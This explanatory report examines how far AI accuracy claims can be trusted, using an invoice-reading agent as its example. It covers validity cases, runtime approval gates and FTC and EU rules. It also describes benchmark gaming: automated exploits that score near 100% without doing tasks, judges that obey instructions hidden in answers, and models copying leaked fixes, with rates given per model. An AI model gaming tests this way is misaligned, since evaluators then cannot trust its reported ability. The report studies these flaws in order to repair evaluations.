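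An operator that holds the data can also choose what to publish. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues warn that the risk of cherry-picking grows with the amount of data, because there are more ways to divide it and so more chances of a good-looking result. They recommend that companies set the reporting period and publish their methods and the human crash rates they will use for comparison, all before the miles accumulate. They also recommend letting outside researchers analyse the data. Waymo now publishes its mileage by small map area and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can recalculate its results, though they still have to trust the mileage.

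The wholesaler would have less evidence. The seller of the invoice agent may have logs from hundreds of customers, but no regulator makes it report errors, and it can advertise the results from whichever customers had the cleanest invoices.

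## The case for claims limited to a stated use and renewed over time

Every test uses particular cases, and every operating record comes from particular customers, software versions and months. Some measurement scholars and engineers conclude that neither can prove a capability in general. In their view, evidence supports a claim about one use, and only until something relevant changes.

The argument starts from validity, which the Stanford HAI brief defines as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores. By this definition, even a faultless test can be poor evidence for a particular claim. The brief adds that developers usually test general-purpose models for abstract skills such as reasoning, rather than performance on a specific task, and assume that these skills will help with many tasks. A buyer still has to find out whether they help with a particular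 task, such as handling invoices.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites an experiment with 1,298 people as evidence that good answers from a model don't guarantee good results for its users. Chatbots did well on ten medical scenarios when researchers tested them alone, but people who used the chatbots identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their ordinary sources of information. Some users left out important details, the models misinterpreted others, and users didn't always follow good advice. The claim that the models "can identify medical conditions" was therefore misleading about what a patient would get from using them, even though it fairly described how they performed alone.

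Even a randomised trial supports a claim only about the use it tested. If doctors in a trial diagnose better with an AI model's help, the result is evidence for that combination of model, doctors and procedure. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the doctors may have caught the model's mistakes, so the trial doesn't show that the model could work alone.

### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim they rely on. They designed it for AI claims about people, such as job applicants and patients, but most of its questions extend easily to an invoice agent.

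The main example is an employer who wants to reject applicants automatically, using a model that predicts who will stay for a year. The model has predicted well for people the company hired in the past, and managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The plan depends on three claims, none of which the evidence establishes. The forecast may not hold for the kinds of applicants the company used to reject, because there is no data on how long they would have stayed. A low score doesn't show poor diligence, because people also leave over bad working conditions or better offers. Even a correct forecast wouldn't show that automatic rejection improves recruitment. An assessor should make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, and should not allow automatic rejection until there is evidence about all applicants and about the effects of the policy.

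An assessor has to consider three types of validity. Construct validity, the main concern of benchmark reviewers, fails when managers read a retention forecast as a measure of character. Internal validity is whether the evidence supports the stated relationship within the setting studied. It would fail for the invoice agent if the test invoices had been in its training data. External validity is whether the result holds for the people, times and workflows of the intended use.

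More data of the same kind can't always settle what a score means. Let o stand for everything the records contain and z for something hidden, such as how the agent finds the date on an invoice. Any theory q about the hidden part gives a joint distribution:

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

Summing over all values of z gives p(o) for any theory q, so theories that disagree about z can fit the records equally well. For example, one invoice agent might read the whole page, while another has learned where each familiar supplier prints the date. Their results could be identical on invoices from those suppliers, and testing them on 10,000 more wouldn't tell them apart, but testing them on a few invoices with the date moved would.

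The validity case consists of seven questions. The right-hand column below applies them to the wholesaler.

| Question | What Mukundan and colleagues ask for | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | The target, population, setting, period and role in the decision | All ten values right on 95% of this year's invoices, without review |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | How people produced the data and labels, and which outcomes are missing | Who wrote the answer key, and whether they skipped illegible scans |
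| What could undermine the inference? | Reasons to exclude rival explanations, and the effect of likely omissions | Whether the agent saw the test invoices in training |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Results for the relevant groups, settings and users | Accuracy on the wholesaler's own mix of invoices |
| What reliance is justified? | Benefits, harms and alternatives, with limits on use | Which invoices the agent may process without a clerk |
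| Who must answer a challenge? | A named provider, user organisation and assessor, and a reviewer who can correct decisions | Whom an unpaid supplier can call |
| When must reliance change? | Failures to monitor, changes that require new evidence, and who can suspend use | A new model version or a new group of suppliers |

The seller and the wholesaler would share this work. The seller can show what the agent does in general and where it is known to fail, but only the wholesaler can show that its own office maintains the test conditions.

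An assessor can then reach one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, as with "understands invoices like an accountant", the seller must reword or withdraw it. If the claim is clear but the evidence is too thin, the wholesaler should get more evidence, narrow the use or not rely on the agent. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use, with monitoring. If new evidence contradicts the claim or an important assumption fails, the wholesaler should suspend the affected use and review past decisions.

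Limiting a claim to a stated use can greatly reduce the number of errors that go unreviewed. If the wholesaler's agent handles 5,000 clean invoices and 5,000 scans a month, it gets 50 of the clean invoices (1%) and 750 of the scans (15%) wrong. If the assessor permits unreviewed use only for clean invoices, clerks have to check all 5,000 scans, but only 50 errors a month go through unreviewed instead of 800.

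Mukundan and colleagues want the evidence required for a validity case to depend on how serious the errors are, who they harm and whether they are reversible, rather than on a universal pass mark. They also oppose averaging the answers into one score, because strong evidence on one question could then hide a serious weakness on another.

### Checks at the moment of use

A validity case may be months old by the time an agent processes a particular invoice. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules for deciding before each consequential action whether an agent may take it. The contract specifies what the agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval, which software components may do which tasks, and what must be recorded at each step.

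It also sets conditions called gates, and the agent may act only if every applicable gate passes. A failed gate blocks the action. An unknown result also blocks it, and the agent must then try again, use another component, ask a person, wait or stop. The rule against paying accounts missing from the supplier list could be one such gate, and it would apply regardless of the agent's confidence in the other nine values. If no clerk is free to review the payment in time, the payment is delayed. An approval covers only the versions of the input, rules and software that the clerk reviewed, so it lapses if any of them changes before the payment.

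The usual alternative is to add up the risks and allow the action if the total is low enough:

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ < τ

Each m is a warning signal, each w is its weight, and τ is the threshold. A serious warning can get lost in the total. Zabolotnii found a software company's worked example in which a message had an 85% probability of asking for someone's login details. With a weight of 0.45, this contributed only 0.38, under the threshold of 0.6, and the message passed.

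To compare the two approaches, Zabolotnii built 174 cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half contained a planted fault, such as writing outside the permitted area or disabling a test, and half were harmless counterparts. At first, the gates let through 7 of the 87 faults. After Zabolotnii improved them, they let through none and refused two harmless changes. A scoring rule with the software company's weights and threshold let through 80 of the faults.

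But with the best settings, chosen in hindsight, the scoring rule made exactly the same decisions as the gates. Zabolotnii proves that for yes-or-no signals that each occur alone in at least one case, the two rules always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With weights of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, any one signal blocks the action if the threshold is 0.25, but no signal can block it alone if the threshold is 0.6. The benefit therefore comes from not letting good results offset a failure, and a suitably adjusted score can do that too.

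The gates did worse on faults that their author hadn't written. An OpenAI model that was given the policy but not the gates wrote another 124 cases, 79 of them with faults, and the gates let 35 faults through. Some of these were fake passwords that the gates are designed to ignore, faults outside their scope, or errors in the test setup. With these resolved, the gates missed 16 of 62 faults, or 26%. The best scoring rule missed the same 16, since neither it nor the gates can block a fault that no detector picks up.

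Zabolotnii also tested the rule that approvals lapse. In 18 scripted sequences, the full contract selected the intended step every time, while a version that let old checks and approvals stand after a change did so in 13. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the intended steps, so the result shows that the software follows the contract but doesn't show that its rules are good ones. In another test with 72 proposed actions, a conventional system with the same record-keeping did as well as the contract. All of the cases were synthetic, and Zabolotnii hasn't measured the practical burdens of refusals, such as delays or queues for reviewers.

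Red Hat, a software company, has built a tool called AgentTrust that checks whether agents behave as their agent cards describe. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose card covers only current weather conditions. AgentTrust reads the card and sends the agent three kinds of request. It asks for the weather in Paris, which the agent should answer, and asks the agent to schedule a meeting, which the agent should refuse. It also asks how much snow fell in Boston last winter, which sounds like the agent's job but falls outside the card because it concerns past weather.

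A language model rates each reply from 0 to 1. If AgentTrust has access to the agent's internal log, it also checks which tools the agent used. It halves a reply's score if the agent used a declared tool for a request it should have refused, and sets the score to zero if the agent answered a weather question from memory. If the agent uses an undeclared tool even once, its entire trust score becomes zero. With the log, AgentTrust can therefore catch an agent that uses an undeclared tool and then politely refuses the request.

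Red Hat says violations cluster in requests that sound like the agent's job, but gives no measured results. It also acknowledges that AgentTrust covers only single exchanges, that agents with dozens of tools are harder to check, and that the judging model may share the agent's weaknesses. The wholesaler would also learn little about accuracy from a good result, because an invoice agent could refuse every unrelated request, use only its declared tools and still misread half the totals.

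### What the law requires of accuracy claims

The Workado case shows how a claim can mislead when the seller drops its conditions. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the students' test on academic text, but promoted the detector mainly for marketing and other everyday writing. The students' best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%.

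The FTC publicised the other well-known figure in the case, 53%, as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, but the complaint gives 53.2% as the share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model caught. Overall accuracy, which also counts human-written text classified correctly, fell from 98.3% on academic text to 74.5% on non-academic text. That drop is still far too large for Workado's claim to hold. A test would have supported a claim of 98.3% accuracy on academic text.

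Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it must have evidence of sufficient quality, quantity and timeliness every time it repeats a claim about a detector's effectiveness, so an old test may no longer be enough. Workado must also keep documents that explain why its test data suit the expected uses and how it kept training data out of the test, along with any evidence that contradicts the claim. These requirements are similar to those of a validity case.

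Buyers may not see any of this evidence. The FTC's notice of the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), described a duty to post a summary of the evidence on the product's web pages, but the final order does not include it. Two advocacy groups asked the agency to require independent testing, and it declined.

The FTC issued the final order on 21 August 2025 for a term of 20 years, and each violation can cost Workado up to $53,088. The agency sometimes reverses itself, as it did in December 2025 when it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). The FTC's case page, *Workado, LLC*, lists the approval of the final order and no later reversal, although it still labels the case "pending".

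The order binds only Workado, but it rests on a ban on deceptive claims that applies to other sellers too. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 in total. It had accused them of falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service based on "active listening".

The FTC challenged Workado's claim after customers had already paid for the product. The European Union's AI Act places duties on sellers in advance, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, which probably excludes an invoice reader. Providers of high-risk systems must state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in its instructions for use. They must also collect and review experience from actual use so they can correct problems. The Act requires a written plan for this monitoring, and the European Commission has until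 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template (Future of Life Institute, *Chapter IX*).

Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

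### Cost, paperwork and the problem of change

Critics think such duties are too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real. Even for the wholesaler, a test with 400 invoices takes 20 hours to prepare if a clerk needs three minutes to write down the correct values for each one. Repeating this with fresh invoices for every monthly update of the agent takes 240 hours a year.

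Some of this cost is avoidable. The wholesaler can test several versions on the same 400 invoices, as long as the seller never sees them and the mix of suppliers stays about the same. Mukundan and colleagues would let many customers share a provider's evidence and require closer review only where the evidence is harder to interpret or mistakes do more harm. The EU has also simplified the documentation requirements for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

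Paperwork is harder to prevent, because a company can answer all seven questions fluently and still have poor evidence. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a completed template gives no assurance. They rely on an assessor who knows the field, can examine the evidence and has the independence to reject it. They also want limits on use built into the software and staff procedures, because people may ignore a warning in a technical file. If the agent may process only clean invoices without human help, the software should send every scan to a clerk.

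Limited claims also depend more on general knowledge of what the agent can do than their advocates tend to stress. Next month's invoices will differ from the ones in the test, so somebody must decide which differences matter. An ordinary invoice from a new supplier probably doesn't call for a new test, while a new model version probably does. A validity case requires the wholesaler to list in advance the changes that call for a new test, but choosing them well requires some understanding of what the agent can do beyond the cases already tested.

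There is also no evidence yet that validity cases lead to better decisions. Mukundan and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether different assessors reach consistent findings and whether the resulting decisions are better than those made under existing oversight.

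## Can a system score well without the capability?

A system can score well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure, and researchers have built programs that do so. It is less clear how often this explains the scores that laboratories publish. Critics of testing distrust scores in general because of the known failures, while advocates think careful test designers can fix the faults.

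In the simplest case, an agent can score well by doing nothing. τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, the agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a database and must follow the airline's policy. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does ignoring the customer. As a result, a do-nothing agent tested by Zhu and colleagues passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. It also passed 6% of the retail tasks.

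An invoice test could have the same fault. If one of the ten values is a discount and 90% of invoices have none, an agent that always leaves the field blank will score 90% on that value without reading any invoices.

### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran an automated program on eight well-known agent benchmarks. The program solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). It also scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. The team mainly blamed poor separation between the agents and the systems that grade them.

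A month later, the same group described BenchJack, a tool that automates such attacks, in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). BenchJack directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark runs and scores, search it for flaws, and write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program has to start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack produced a working program for each of the ten benchmarks it was applied to, and nine of these programs scored close to 100%.

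It also found 219 separate flaws, which the researchers sort into eight classes. Four involve poor separation between the agent and the grader. The two may share a computer, the grader may run code that the agent supplied or accept results that the agent can alter, or the agent may have more permissions than it needs. In a fifth class, the agent can access the correct answers. The other three are loose text matching, gaps in the scoring logic, and AI judges that follow instructions hidden in an answer.

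These attacks prove that a system can get a near-perfect score without the ability. They don't show that any published score was obtained this way, because BenchJack studied each benchmark's code solely to get around it. Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks, alternating attacks with fixes. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, the share of tasks open to attack fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it fell to zero within three rounds. This supports the advocates of testing, although a different attacker might still find flaws.

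### The fall of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project, along with the code as it stood before the fix. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems chosen after software engineers reviewed 1,699 to remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Laboratories later quoted the score in their model launches.

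OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other serious faults.

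The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. These faults make capable agents fail, so by themselves they lower scores. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence of tests that pass wrong solutions, which is nearly the reverse of what OpenAI reported.

Contamination can help an agent pass tests with such faults. If a hidden test requires a function name that nobody could infer, an agent that remembers the original fix will pass, while an equally skilled agent without that memory will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software, and the hidden tests required that parameter.

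OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over 15 turns each. For some problems, each model could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description, and Gemini once did so from the problem's ID alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so it doesn't show how much their scores gained. The gain can be large. A study of two older coding benchmarks by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and on the least similar ones. Common kinds of problem may also be easier, which could account for part of the gap.

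OpenAI recommended that laboratories switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI retracted its recommendation.

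Most of these faults also make good solutions fail. Tests that let incomplete solutions through affected only 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers'. This makes the top score of 80.3%, or about 587 passes, puzzling. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents' review found only about 30 tasks with tests that were too lenient. Even if the model passed all of those, about 26 passes remain on tasks whose faults should have made success harder. The model could have passed some of these by guessing what the tests required, and others from memory or by copying.

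Agents could copy the human fix because the files they received included the project's later history. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported on an audit by Datacurve, which found that Claude had passed some tasks by reading the answer. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in the result. But Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, also found copying, and in mid-June it replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents.

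That one replacement raised the score of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This put Codex ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

SWE-bench Pro has not returned to the index. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes the current version, which averages three other tests. Some evaluators still use SWE-bench Pro but have repaired it themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes closing the leaks in its own runs, and warns that the official files may still have them and that its fixes may be incomplete. A SWE-bench Pro score therefore means little unless the evaluators state which leaks they closed. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but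 not its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed.

### From the score back to the run

These cases have different causes, but in each one an agent could earn points without the ability under test. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call the missing property "protocol validity". A score supports a capability claim only if the agent needs that capability to earn it. This extends the conditions of task and outcome validity to everything an agent can see or change during a test. They write the protocol as

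P = {E, I, S, V}

E is the environment, such as the folder and tools the invoice agent uses. I is the flow of information, including anything that reaches the agent by accident. S is the scoring function, which awards the points, and V is the verification, which provides evidence that the agent earned them as intended. Most benchmarks have a well-defined S and little or no V.

A score becomes misleading in three steps. Suppose the tester leaves the answer key in the same folder as the invoices. The protocol has now exposed a shortcut, but the score is still sound if the agent never opens the file. If the agent copies values from the key, it has exploited the shortcut. If the tester then reports the result as accuracy in reading invoices, the score misleads. The size of the error is

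G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same tasks without it. If the agent gets 95% with the key in the folder and 85% after the tester removes it, G is 10 percentage points.

Shao and colleagues looked for all three steps in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks, using an AI judge that had to cite evidence for each step. The share of runs with a misleading score varied by benchmark from zero to 67%, and was highest on Frontier Science, whose problems should require independent scientific reasoning. In most of the misleading runs, the agent had found the paper behind the problem and transcribed its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.85 on average and the others 0.40, though other differences between the runs may account for some of the gap.

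The rates don't show how common the problem is across benchmarks. For five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious. Four of the five sets with no misleading runs came from internal test suites, which outsiders can't check.

An audit like this needs a log, the record of what the agent received, did and submitted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should always read the logs, because a pass looks the same whether the agent repaired a bug or copied the repair. Logs also show when a failure was unfair, for example because a tool was missing or the grader rejected a correct answer.

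Their main example is again the airline section of τ-bench. They ran 13 models and measured how many tasks each model passed five times out of five. AI judges read the logs for signs of faulty tasks, and the researchers checked every suspect task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or grading. Without these 25 tasks, the models' average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The benchmark can therefore score leading models too low, as well as reward an agent for doing nothing.

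GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about equally well, but the logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a simulated customer pressed for something the policy ruled out, such as a refund.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections. One is that a well-built test makes log reading unnecessary. They reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut, and the history of SWE-bench Pro supports this. Another is that a success achieved through a shortcut should still count, since finding shortcuts is also a skill. That is true, but the wholesaler is paying for a different skill, and a system that relied on an answer key in the test won't have one for next month's invoices.

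The remaining objection is that AI judges that read long logs also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues think that spotting a given behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and the evidence partly supports them. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, the judge used by Shao and colleagues found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest runs. These counts exclude three runs in which the model seemed to answer from memory. Memory is a more basic limit on this method because a model that learned the answer in training may leave no trace of it in the log.

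### Exploitable or exploited?

Defenders of published scores can reply that a weakness in a test matters only if somebody used it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked the logs of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks for such use. They work for Scale AI, the company that created SWE-bench Pro. They counted a violation only if the log showed a definite shortcut, a deliberate choice to use it, and an effect on the grade. Two of them labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31, and their AI judges' labels matched theirs on all 31.

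The comparison of models on SWE-bench Pro covered tasks they had passed, and a task counted if any passing attempt at it involved a violation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

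The reply therefore holds for GPT-6 Astra but fails badly for Fable 5 on the same benchmark. Rates also differ between benchmarks. Luo and colleagues report rates of about 1% to 13% for recent models on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. The comparisons are rough because the models did not all have the same access to the internet or to project histories.

Even a confirmed violation doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had used a shortcut on 12 of those 13, so its passes there probably overstated its ability. But GPT-6 Astra passed 96 of the 104 tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had often used shortcuts, and it did so without them. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have copied some answers that it could have worked out. A log can show that a model passed by using a shortcut, but finding out whether it could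 have passed without one requires another attempt with the shortcut closed.

According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four agent benchmarks that Poolside used to test these two models were open to cheating to some degree. Poolside removed the leaked project histories, then checked every run with an AI judge, reviewed the results by hand, and found no significant cheating. Poolside was checking its own work, but its checks are still better evidence than merely noting that a flaw might never have been used.

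### What remains without the suspect benchmarks

If inflated scores distorted the whole picture of AI progress, removing doubtful benchmarks should change how the models rank. Zhu (2026) tried this in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of AI prices. The study combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate for each of 782 models, using ten older benchmarks to link the scores of early and recent models. Of the nine older benchmarks that could be tested, six favoured models from particular years more than the models' general ability would predict. Contamination would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

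Zhu dropped the six suspect benchmarks and estimated everything again. For the 496 models in the comparison, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that the broad ranking of models doesn't depend on those six. But it concerns possible contamination, not the kind of cheating the Berkeley team demonstrated, and Zhu notes that the remaining benchmarks may be contaminated too.

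A correlation of 0.998 also allows more movement than it seems to. The formula for a rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places that a model moves and n is the number of models. With 496 models and a correlation of 0.998, the typical move (the root mean square of d) is about nine places. That hardly matters for separating strong models from weak ones, but a buyer choosing among the top five could easily end up with a different winner, as happened when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro.

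The distances between models changed more than their order did. Zhu used the distances to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Taking the capability estimates at face value, Zhu found that the price fell by 59% a year with all ten anchors and by 32% without the six. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the change was smaller, from 40% to 29%, and could have been due to chance. The wholesaler needs to know a model's level as well as its ranking, and Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about levels or the size of improvements.

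### What would settle the question

No study can settle whether a system can score well without the capability for all benchmarks, because the answer depends on the model, the test and the version of each. For a particular score, three kinds of evidence together would come close to settling it.

One safeguard is to test the grader itself. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 coding tasks written by working engineers. Before release, each task's grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both untouched code and a change with no effect. This check would have exposed the fault in τ-bench. Nearly half of the tasks also come with other sample solutions, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones, which the grader has to classify correctly. To limit contamination, 76 tasks remain secret. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a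 difference that could be due to chance. The controls don't check how an agent reached its solution, so an agent that found a reference solution would still get full marks.

The second is a rerun of the same model on the same tasks with the shortcut closed, which measures G directly. A fix may not fully close the shortcut. Luo and colleagues describe one that blocked the route an agent had used but left the same information reachable by another route. They therefore had agents attempt the repaired tasks and audited every new pass. After the final repairs, no agent reached the protected information and every pass was legitimate, but they did this in only three case studies.

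The third is to publish an audit trail with every leaderboard score, as Ganhotra proposes. It would list the faults that reviewers found, any requirements built into the hidden tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark. Ganhotra would like the same for laboratories' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect.

The wholesaler can do much of this in an afternoon. It can give its grader a blank file, a file of values from the wrong invoices, and a perfect answer, and check whether the scores make sense. Then it can move the answer key to another computer, run the agent on invoices that the seller has never seen, and read the logs of a few dozen passes.

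## How far does a test result reach beyond the cases tested?

Suppose the wholesaler has run a sound test, with a working grader and no leaked answers, and the invoice agent read all ten values correctly on 190 of 200 invoices. That is 95%, the rate the seller advertised, but it was measured on invoices the wholesaler already has, and the agent's job is to read next month's.

### What 200 invoices can show

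Another 200 invoices would probably have produced a slightly different score. A confidence interval shows how large such differences could be. The textbook formula is

p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured score, n is the number of invoices, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the invoice agent it gives 92.0% to 98.0%.

This formula is unreliable for small tests and for scores close to 0% or 100%. An agent that reads 20 invoices out of 20 correctly gets an interval of zero width, as if 20 invoices could prove it perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Bayesian methods or an interval that Edwin Wilson devised in 1927:

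(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.95 and n = 200, the Wilson interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. The test is therefore compatible with about 270 to 900 faulty invoices a month. Halving the width takes about four times as many invoices. With 760 right out of 800, the interval runs from 93.3% to 96.3%. Very small tests give much wider intervals. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 30 cases and a score of 88%, where the Wilson interval runs from 71.9% to 95.5%.

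Both formulas assume that the result on one invoice is unrelated to the result on the next. But invoices from one supplier share a layout, so an agent that misreads one will often misread the others. Suppose the 200 invoices came from 20 suppliers, ten from each, and the agent got each supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong. The test would then contain only 20 independent observations, and 19 successes would give an interval of 76.4% to 99.1%.

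Most tests fall somewhere between these extremes. A common approximation divides the number of invoices by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of invoices per supplier and r is the correlation between results on two invoices from the same supplier. If m is 10 and r is 0.2, the 200 invoices are worth about 71 unrelated ones, and the interval widens to roughly 87% to 98%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for related questions also fails in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that allowed for the grouping gave intervals that were right as often as they should be. The wholesaler will learn more from one invoice each from 200 suppliers than from ten each from 20.

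NIST's February 2026 report on statistical models distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running the agent ten times on the same 200 invoices would measure its benchmark accuracy very precisely, but its generalized accuracy would have a wider uncertainty interval, because another sample of invoices might be easier or harder. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

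Comparing two agents takes fewer invoices if both read the same ones. Suppose a second agent gets 184 right, failing on the same ten invoices as the first agent and on six more. Its Wilson interval, 87.4% to 95.0%, overlaps with the first agent's. But their results differ on only six invoices, and the first agent is right on all of them. If the agents were equally good, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that the same one would be right on all six.

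### A different mix of invoices

A confidence interval allows for the luck of the draw, but it assumes that next month's invoices come from the same source as the test invoices. Suppose the agent gets 98% of typed invoices right and 68% of handwritten ones. Its overall accuracy is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where each a is the accuracy on one kind of invoice and each w is that kind's share of the total. If 90% of invoices are typed, accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. If handwritten invoices rise to 40% of the total, it is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 68% = 86%, or 1,400 faulty invoices a month. This is well below the interval of 91.0% to 97.3%, and a larger test with the old mix would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong figure.

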